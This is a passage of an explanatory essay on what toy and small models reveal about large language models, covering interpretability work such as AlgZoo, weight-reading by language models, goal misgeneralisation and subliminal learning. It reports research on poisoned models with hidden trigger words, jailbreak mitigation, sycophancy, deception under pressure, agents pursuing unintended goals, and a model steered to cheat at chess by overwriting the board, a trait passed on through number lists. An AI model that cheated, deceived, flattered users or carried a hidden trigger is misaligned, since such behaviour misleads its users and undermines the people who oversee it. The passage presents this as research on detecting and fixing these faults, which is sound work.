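- **Depo:** follow a chain of links listed in the prompt for up to 16 steps.
- **Brevo:** find everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly.
- **Capo:** memorise invented biographies.
- **Mano:** work out nested sums, differences and products modulo 23.
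- **Lano:** produce sequences that follow an invented grammar.

The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. On these tasks, the gap between two designs could be as wide as 90% versus 5%.

The experiments led Allen-Zhu to add what the paper calls Canon layers, which mix each position's activations with those of the three positions before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

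The w's are learned weights, one for each entry of h. Olsson and colleagues made a similar change when they let attention heads mix each key with the previous one, which allowed induction in a single layer. On one version of Depo, a standard transformer almost always failed at four steps, while one with Canon layers was right more than half the time at eight.

Allen-Zhu also tested three linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at every token. GLA is the simplest, while Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Mamba2 update the memory by more elaborate rules. With Canon layers, GLA did about as well as GDN and better than Mamba2 overall. This suggests that much of the benefit of the elaborate rules comes from mixing neighbouring tokens. All three linear models stored more facts than transformers but could follow only much shorter chains.

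### Which predictions held at 8 billion parameters?

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of real text. This was enough to check several of the earlier findings:

| Finding in the small models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
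| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in all eight matched pairs |
| Canon layers help GLA most and Mamba2 least | Not visible | Held in almost every case |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Differences within the noise | Held on the average of 13 benchmarks |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from the prompt | Visible but less convincing | Held |
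| Linear models learn to follow chains more slowly | All models failed | Still impossible to tell |

Results from the small models were a better guide to which design would win than to the size of its advantage. Canon layers had doubled or quadrupled the length of the chains that small transformers could follow. In the 8-billion-parameter transformer, they raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.6 to 62.4. That gain is still useful, since the model with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the final score of the model without them.

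The retrieval finding held up well. Models read five people's birth years, spread through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and then had to give one person's birth year. At 8 billion parameters, both transformers were right more than 97% of the time, while the best linear model was right 68% of the time. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the linear models' weakness, and some linear models scored higher on them than the transformers.

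One claim from Part 4.1, that adding Canon layers never hurts a linear model, did not hold. When Allen-Zhu added them to the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2, it scored about 2 points lower on MMLU than it did without them, and it stayed behind throughout the second half of training.

The claim about chains remains untested on real text. In the simplest version of the task, a model reads that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, along with two similar pairs, and has to give Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Allen-Zhu concludes that synthetic tasks are better for comparing designs on such skills. That may be true, but the only evidence that these tasks predict larger models'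 performance on this skill is that other predictions based on them were correct.

It is also not always clear whether the predictions came before the results. Allen-Zhu describes the results as predicted in advance, but added the GDN experiments in a later version of Part 4.1, and that version already mentions early results from the large models.

A run on the synthetic tasks takes about 10 to 128 GPU-hours, while a run on a trillion tokens of real text takes about 7,000 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 40,000 (roughly $100,000) for an 8-billion-parameter one. The 64 large runs used about 1.2 million GPU-hours in total, enough for at least 10,000 runs on the synthetic tasks.

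### Testing two sizes in one study

Few alignment researchers could train 64 large models to check a finding. It is cheaper to pair a small model trained from scratch with a released one. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *At the Edge of Understanding* to study what happens inside a language model when its input differs from its training data.

How a model processes unfamiliar input, such as typos, is hard to study in a released model because its training text contains almost everything, including spelling mistakes. One study therefore trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, which should contain essentially no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how a word split into tokens. The study then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and found that nearly 30% more features were active in the sixth of its eight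 layers when every word contained a typo than for the same text without typos.

The same test on Llama 3.1 8B used a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had already published. Typos in only 5% of the words in MMLU questions lowered the model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. As in the small model, the number of active features rose with more typos. This agreement is encouraging, but the cause may not be exactly the same. Llama's tokens are longer, so a typo can also break a word into more pieces, which might activate extra features. The small model was built to exclude this explanation.

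Suresh and colleagues used the released model, Llama, for an experiment that wouldn't have been possible with a story generator. They collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and found that successful ones activated more features than unsuccessful ones. They then fine-tuned Llama so that its features on successful jailbreaks looked more like those on unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while the model's MMLU score fell by only 0.09 points. The model also refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse more often.

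## Can even a tiny model be fully explained?

Researchers have explained the transformer that adds modulo 113 in more detail than almost any other trained network, yet the formulas in that explanation don't fit 79 of its 512 neurons well. The field has no agreed standard for deciding whether this counts as a full explanation.

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) proposes a strict standard for explaining a model and supplies small trained models to try it on. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, fewer than Karpathy's name generator. Some are transformers, but the three that ARC analyses in detail are recurrent networks, which have no attention. They read a sequence one item at a time and carry a short list of hidden values from each step to the next. The largest model that ARC thinks it more or less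 understands has 32 parameters.

### Two tests of an explanation

For ARC, explaining a trained model means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is an estimate of its accuracy deduced from the weights. The usual alternative is random sampling, where the model is run on many random inputs and the right answers are counted. This gives the accuracy but no reason for it. A mechanistic estimate can still be bad. For example, if a model chooses between 10 answers, 10% is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis.

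ARC therefore compares mechanistic estimates with sampling. If a model's accuracy is p, estimating it from N random inputs gives an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For a model that is 95.3% accurate, an estimate from 1,000 inputs is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if its squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. Any method can be right about one model by luck, so ARC averages the error over many slightly different models, made by adding noise to the weights.

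Surprise accounting is a stricter test that measures surprise in bits. Finding that a weight is positive when it could equally have been negative adds 1 bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. The total includes every fact about the weights that the explanation uses, plus whatever is still surprising about the model's accuracy given the explanation. ARC calls an understanding full if this total is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the model, which roughly measure how improbable it would be to find such good weights by chance. This rules out explanations that are only long lists of facts, since checking 1,000 correct answers to two-way questions would add about 1,000 bits.

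### Ten parameters

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. At each step, the network reads a number x and updates its hidden values h:

new h = ReLU(A h + B x)

After the last number, the model multiplies h by a third matrix, C, to get one logit for each position. A, B and C contain all its parameters.

The smallest of these networks has two hidden values and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand, using only weights of 1 and −1. When it reads 3 and then 5, its hidden values go from (3, 0) to (2, 0) and its logits are 2 and −2, so it correctly picks the first position. For any two numbers x₀ and x₁, its final hidden values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so only the one that matches the answer is positive.

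The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but they don't balance exactly. Because it has no biases, the difference between its logits is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six wedges of the plane. In four wedges, the network is right because the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so a₀ and a₁ would have to be equal there for perfect accuracy, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

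This tilts the network's dividing line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of those two wedges. ARC draws the inputs from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The error rate should therefore be 1/2,048 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The estimate takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate.

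The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them, 4 for which coefficient is larger in the first four wedges, and 22 for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about this much optimisation, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. But checking the wedges one at a time is close to brute force. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for a much deeper network this method would need far more bits than the weights contain.

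### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four hidden values, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and its estimate roughly matched the result from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the ten-parameter network.

The third network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Checking regions was no longer practical, so ARC looked for meaningful neurons, as researchers do in larger models. It found five that depend very little on the others:

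- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, ignoring the latest one (or zero, if the others are all negative).
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum.
- Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one.
- Neurons 6 and 1 do the same as neuron 7, but ignore the second-latest and third-latest numbers respectively.

Suppose the inputs so far are 4, 9 and 6. Neuron 7's value is 3, which is the largest number, 9, minus the latest, 6. Neuron 6 leaves out the 9, so its value is 6 minus 6, or 0. Comparing maxima like these helps because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten such maxima and is 99% accurate.

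But the hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained network can't be an exact copy of this design. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the hand-built version. ARC also hadn't dealt with the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex. It couldn't use its partial understanding of the network to estimate the network's accuracy adequately, so it challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling.

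### Attempts on the challenge

Readers of the forum LessWrong made some progress. One found that the signals reaching four of the neurons were almost exactly a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depended on how long ago the largest had appeared (R² = 0.992). This reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the pattern.

Another reader, Keane, set every number except the largest two to zero, and the network then got every answer right. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged its accuracy. The network seemed to encode its answer in two different ways, depending on which of the two largest numbers came first. Keane also noted that once you know which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear and much easier to analyse. But someone replied that a mechanistic estimate would require deducing such patterns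 from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a method that meets the challenge. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates the average output of a wide MLP with random weights more accurately than sampling, without running the network. The method breaks down in deeper networks, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, so ARC started a public contest to improve on it. Trained networks are the eventual goal, but AIcrowd, which organises the contest with ARC, calls them "remarkably hard". Even on untrained networks, careful sampling was still the best approach in the first phase, according to *Predicting a network without running*, a personal account of the contest.

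The conjecture behind this work is called the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025). Roughly, it holds that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable advice about the model's structure. ARC had also hoped that mechanistic methods could always do slightly better. On 4 December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported that this is true for several mathematical structures, but that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general claim. The original conjecture remains open.

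### Proofs about small transformers

Some researchers have tried to prove a model's accuracy, which is harder than estimating it. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that output the largest of a few numbers. Running a model on every possible input would prove such a bound, but four numbers below 64 already give about 16.8 million inputs. Understanding the mechanism allows a shorter proof, because one step can then cover many inputs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

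The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated. Each simplified description of a weight matrix leaves a remainder that looks like noise. A proof has to allow for all the remainders adding up in the worst possible way, so the accuracy it guarantees can be far below the model's real accuracy. A mechanistic estimate avoids this by giving a best guess instead of a guarantee. ARC had looked for such an estimate on a similar task in January 2024, when Wu tried to estimate the average probability that a small model gives to the right maximum (*max of k Heuristic Estimator*).

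### Puzzles with known answers

In February 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper published a transformer that labels pairs of numbers as true or false, and challenged readers to recover the secret rule behind its training labels. The first answer, *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, described how the network works but did not recover the rule. It argued that the network had never learned the rule, so the rule could not be read off the weights. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk.

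A later solver thought there was a more coherent explanation of the network. If you draw the labels as a grid of red and blue squares, each row follows one of six patterns, such as all red or blue then red. The solver argued that the network learns each row's pattern and roughly where the colour changes. Adding up the contributions of four of its 1,024 MLP neurons reproduced 98.7% of its answers. Casper found this convincing but noted that the two solutions described the same process fairly differently. He still wanted to know why the network's mistakes clustered near the rule's curved boundaries.

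Knowing the rule behind the data therefore isn't enough to determine what the network does. This also limits other puzzles that use trained networks, such as the monthly ones in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*. One of these, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, uses a 9,600-parameter transformer that counts the different symbols in a list of ten. The task is known, but nobody has an answer key for the mechanism. Jane Street avoided this problem in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* by designing a network and publishing its weights.

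Anthropic's *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) also starts from a known mechanism, a network that computes absolute values. Researchers trained a transcoder to imitate it. When one input appeared very often in the training data, the transcoder could learn a separate feature for that input. This gave the right output with fewer active features, but the network did not work that way, so an explanation based on the transcoder would be wrong. Training the transcoder to match the network's response to small changes in the input helped correct this. In real models, researchers have no known mechanism to check a transcoder against, which is a reason for caution about the transcoder features that Anthropic used to trace addition in Claude.

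### Language models that read weights

Explaining even a small network by hand is slow, so researchers have begun asking language models to do it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of four game-playing networks as text. Without any tools, Astra correctly named all four games: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. The Breakout network has 17,253 weights.

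Naming the game doesn't require a full understanding of the network. The networks read a 10-by-10 grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt labels these channels. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) uses a few lines of code to turn the first layer's weights into heat maps, and argues that a person could recognise at least three of the games from them. In Breakout, for example, the player's positions form a row along the bottom. If nothing ever appears in a cell during training, its weights stay close to their small starting values, so the maps mainly show where things were in the game rather than how the network chooses its moves.

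In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) shuffled the weights and found that Astra's answers fell to chance, which confirmed that it was reading them. They then trained networks on three games not in the original experiment. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time, but wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In another game, the network controls a falling asteroid while a spaceship fires at it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly, but it called the game Frogger and never recognized that the ship was firing. It inferred an unusual mechanic only once, when it worked out in one run of three that "up" and "down" fired shots.

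Replications with Claude also found that much of the performance came from recall. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the networks took an Atari console's memory as input instead of a grid. Claude could tell from the weights which memory addresses mattered, but often relied on what it remembered about the games to say what they contained. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on small image networks. It recognised familiar patterns, but there was no evidence that it could trace an arbitrary network's computation.

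Researchers can train a language model to follow a small transformer's computation. *Weight Oracles* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the outputs of small transformers from their weights, and the model reached 99.0% accuracy on transformers it hadn't seen. But predicting a network's outputs doesn't explain them, any more than running the network would.

Astra did better at explaining trained networks when it could run code. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra identified the copying heads in three small language models without error. It did this by multiplying weight matrices, much as Elhage and colleagues had done.

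Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could detect a hidden fault from a model's weights alone. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned one of each pair so that a trigger word would make it write gibberish. Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training. When the researchers added the poison afterwards, it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, which could be luck. It never found the trigger or described the behaviour.

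One network has been completely explained, but Astra had written it rather than trained it. Asked to play Breakout, Astra chose all 20,486 of the network's weights itself and set all but 815 to zero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately translated the weights back into Python programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two hidden units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. This network has 47 times as many parameters as the one ARC couldn't explain, so size alone doesn't make a network hard to explain. Trained networks lack the clear division into steps that a programmer, or Astra, would give them.

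### What failure at 432 parameters means for large models

Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to explain such a model completely should therefore be able to explain a network that does only that. It expects that explaining a few hundred parameters will have to become fairly easy before anyone can explain billions.

This is convincing about complete explanations, but small networks may be harder to read than their size suggests. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, while ARC's clean design for the same task uses 22, so the network may have to combine steps that a larger one would keep separate. Cammarata claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The headline of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*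 shows that this claim is disputed. Even if it is correct, understanding individual neurons may not be enough to explain a model, since ARC also had readable neurons and couldn't estimate the network's accuracy from them.

A partial explanation can still be useful. Takehi and colleagues let Astra use Python to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small released model that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra traced the problem to one direction in the outputs of two MLP layers and removed it by editing 0.016% of the weights, without needing to explain the rest of the model. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. However, the edit only removed an obstacle, and Maier notes that nobody compared it with simpler ways of stopping the loops. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from full reverse-engineering towards this kind of practical problem, as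 it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

Partial explanations are least reliable for estimating the chance of failures too rare to appear in tests, which is the problem ARC most wants to solve. *ARC progress update* gives the example of an output that depends on three independent conditions. If a model fails only when all three hold, and each holds for 1 input in 1,000, sampling would need about a billion inputs to find one failure, but someone who knew this structure could measure each condition with a few thousand. If two of the conditions always occurred together, the real failure rate would be 1,000 times higher than the estimate, and an explanation that missed this could still look nearly complete.

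ARC's plan, however, doesn't require people to understand the structure. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model and pass it directly to an algorithm that estimates the risk. People trying to explain the 432-parameter network have only its finished weights. Their failure so far is therefore stronger evidence against reverse-engineering large models by hand than against ARC's plan. However, nobody has yet shown that the plan works on a trained network of even this size.

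## What can a small model not show about a large one?

Researchers can ask how a network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest number in a list, but not whether it flatters its users. Many alignment questions arise only when a model already has certain abilities:

| Question | What the model must already be able to do |
|---|---|
| How does a network store many features? | Fit its training data |
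| Does an agent pursue the goal its designers intended? | Act competently in unfamiliar situations |
| Can a model pass on a trait through unrelated data? | Learn from another model's outputs |
| Does training on people's preferences have unwanted effects? | Write answers good enough for people to compare |
| Does a model give in to a user's mistaken opinion? | Know the right answer and understand the opinion |
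| Does it say things it knows to be false? | Know facts and hold a conversation about them |
| Does it behave differently when someone is testing it? | Tell a test from ordinary use |

Small networks trained from scratch can meet the first three requirements, but the last four need a model that has already learned a lot from text. Models usually do this through pretraining, the long first stage of training in which they learn to predict huge amounts of writing.

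A researcher could invent a synthetic version of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They might pair each sum in the training data with an "opinion" token and reward a small network for repeating the opinion. The network would learn to repeat it, but only because the researcher had put that behaviour into the data. This wouldn't explain why chatbots become sycophantic when their developers are trying to make them honest.

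### Ten failures that need a pretrained model

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten failures that a deployed chatbot could plausibly show, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The experiments used released models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Deception, for example, meant a model contradicting its own knowledge under pressure, so the experiment needed a model that had some knowledge to contradict.

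AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for the remedies. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on the target model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and received a score from a separate program. For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

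(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. Methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities didn't count.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up when Chen and colleagues applied the methods they selected to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

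Most of the methods relied on the target model's existing abilities. About three-quarters used text that the target had written. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the target on its own non-sycophantic answers. Such data requires a network that can write answers. The agents also had to change the model's weights, which is impossible through prompting alone.

Chen and colleagues then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, letting Claude Sonnet 5 choose only the training data. In about 60 hours, the early version's score in simulated conversations that probe for all ten failures reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. They warn that their results cover only failures that existing tests can measure. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

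### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Other safety questions can be studied in much less capable models. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This can be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

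*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The researchers trained small networks, not transformers, to play simple video games from pixels. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

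The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place during training, so the data didn't show which goal the designers intended. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was also enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

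An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later rerun in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, close to the rate expected by chance. Langosco and colleagues estimated the accidental rate with an agent that couldn't see the coin. Their normal agent missed the coin less often than that agent did, so it hadn't learned to ignore coins completely.

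In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether such an agent is pursuing a goal at all. For a sequence of actions τ, they calculate

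p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

where R runs over possible reward functions and η(R) is how plausible each one is beforehand. They then do the same for policies that aren't optimising anything. If the first probability is higher on average but the agent earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralised its goal.

These experiments establish that training on the right reward doesn't guarantee the right goal, since one clear counterexample from a small agent is enough to show that. Predicting which wrong goal a large model would learn is much harder. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as if colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally mattered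 more in their mazes. Both studies trained agents from pixels with the same learning algorithm, yet the preferred feature differed, so it is a poor guide to what a language model would prefer.

Brown and Young mainly wanted to know what happens when training has several stages, as it does for language models. They trained 108 agents, 96 of them on two goals in succession, such as a diamond and then a cross. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

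Agents trained on one goal and then on a second for 3 million steps still valued features that only the first goal had. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, agents valued it more and learned much less about the second goal's new features. Early training might leave similar traces in a language model that later training doesn't remove, but Brown and Young tested only maze agents.

### Learning digits from noise

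Developers often train a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, a method called distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up traits unrelated to those outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the original model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Harmful traits might therefore spread through training data that looks harmless.

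Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 13 outputs, of which ten stand for the digits and three stand for nothing. The experiment has three steps:

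1. The teacher trains on 50,000 images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The three spare outputs change too, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
2. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did. It trains on 60,000 images of random noise, and its only task is to match the teacher's spare outputs.
3. The researchers test the student on real digits.

The student never trained on a digit or a label, but it classified an average of 55.28% of the test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.16% for a network with one hidden layer. When the student started from different random weights, its accuracy was 9.52%, no better than guessing.

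A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why the shared start matters. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step from the shared weights, and call the change in its weights t. Let J be the table that gives the effect of each weight on each spare output. The teacher's spare outputs then change by approximately Jt, and this is the gap the student has to close. If the student minimises the squared error, its first step is

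s = η Jᵀ J t

where η is a small positive number. The dot product of the two steps measures how far they point in the same direction:

s · t = η ‖Jt‖²

The dot product of the two steps can't be negative, so the student's step never goes against the teacher's. If the teacher's step changed the spare outputs at all, the student's step goes at least partly in the same direction. The teacher's step reduced its error on digits, so a small enough step by the student should reduce the student's error too. If the student had started from different weights than the teacher, the gap between their outputs would mostly reflect the different starting points, and closing it would teach the student little about digits.

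*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this result concerns the first step from a shared start and doesn't guarantee that later steps will also help. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the rest of training. On 78% of steps, the direction that matched the spare outputs also slightly improved the student's digit recognition. The effect at each step was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 0 means that two directions are at right angles and 1 means that they are the same. But when they removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before. Almost all of what the student learned about digits therefore came from these small effects adding up.

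### What changed in language models

Starting the teacher and student from the same weights also mattered in language models. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a hidden preference for cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on its output. The copy named cats as its favourite animal 91.1% of the time, up from 3.1%. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls didn't transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

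Subliminal learning also occurred under different training conditions in the digit classifier and in language models. The classifier learns subliminally when all its weights are free to change, and Cloud and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, made little difference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer in three language models when they trained all the weights. Transfer appeared when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, restricted to a limited number of directions. It also needed an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, although Blank and colleagues acknowledge that another group got the effect with plain gradient descent.

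Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was strongest when LoRA allowed an intermediate number of directions, and that it also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its preferences when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% when it had none, not far above the original model's 8.9%. They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably.

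Later results make it harder to dismiss the transfer of behavior through number lists. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a language model, the teacher, to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board. They then trained another copy of the model, the student, on lists of numbers the teacher wrote. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. After training on number lists, the student did this for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. These experiments also used LoRA, and in both the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone.

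The digit classifier experiment correctly showed that starting from the same initial weights matters, but it provided no evidence that language models would need LoRA or a matching prompt. The theorem gives the direction of the student's first step but not the size of the final effect, so nobody could have used it to work out how much a developer should worry about subliminal learning in practice.

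### The case for toy models

Toy models can help researchers understand large ones in two ways. Some of their circuits, such as induction heads, recur in larger models. Toy models also help researchers develop methods and ways of thinking, such as focusing on the residual stream. This second benefit doesn't require any particular circuit to recur, but it is harder to assess because some methods that work well on small networks fail on larger ones.

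Defenders of toy models often compare them to model organisms in biology. The comparison is a good argument for starting with something simple, but a weaker one for expecting the results to carry over to large models. Mendel worked out basic rules of heredity from peas because he could isolate, cross and count their traits. Medical researchers still use mice because they can run controlled experiments on them, even though many drugs that cure mice fail in people. But mice and people share a common ancestor and much of their biology, and long experience gives researchers some idea of how often a result in mice holds in people. A network trained only on modular addition shares far less with a language model, and researchers have no comparable record of how often results from one hold in the other.

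Researchers can instead study one narrow task inside a large model, but an explanation that fits the chosen prompts can be misleading. Features that are inactive on those prompts may overlap with the ones under study and become active on other prompts. A network trained only on that task avoids this problem because researchers can study it on everything it learned to do. They know what they have left out, though they may not know how much the network resembles a large model.

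Liu proposes connecting toy and real models through a series of small changes, which could be used to measure how closely they resemble each other. If the two models behave differently, the difference must appear at some step, and finding that step is informative in itself. For subliminal learning, researchers could gradually change the digit classifier into a pretrained transformer and look for the point at which training all the weights stops working.

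### The case against

Researchers can easily form an elegant theory about a toy model, confirm it there, and never check whether it describes a real language model. Large models are messy, so a theory that leaves out their complications may be true only of the toy model.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) urged researchers to work on problems that matter, and not only on toy problems that demonstrate a method in the hope that others will use it. Potts, who works in the field, thought interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix it. But Potts credited the discovery of induction heads, which came from work on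 a two-layer network, with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers.

Another criticism is that researchers choose tasks they expect to be able to explain. Modular addition has a neat solution in trigonometry, which made it easier to recognise what the network had learned. If networks with messier solutions rarely lead to papers, the published successes will make neural networks look easier to understand than they are. Even within modular addition, Zhong and colleagues left the networks without clear circles largely unexplained. AlgZoo partly answers this criticism because it includes a network that the Alignment Research Center tried and failed to explain.

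In late 2025, researchers debated whether interpretability should aim to understand networks completely or follow Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision. A pragmatist has reason to drop a toy model that doesn't soon help with a real one. If the goal is complete understanding, failing to explain a small network is a reason to keep working on it, because a large one is unlikely to be easier.

### When to trust a toy result

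Whichever vision they prefer, readers of a new toy result can ask which assumption produced it, whether that assumption holds in large models, and what prediction about large models could turn out to be wrong. Here is how some of the best-known results do:

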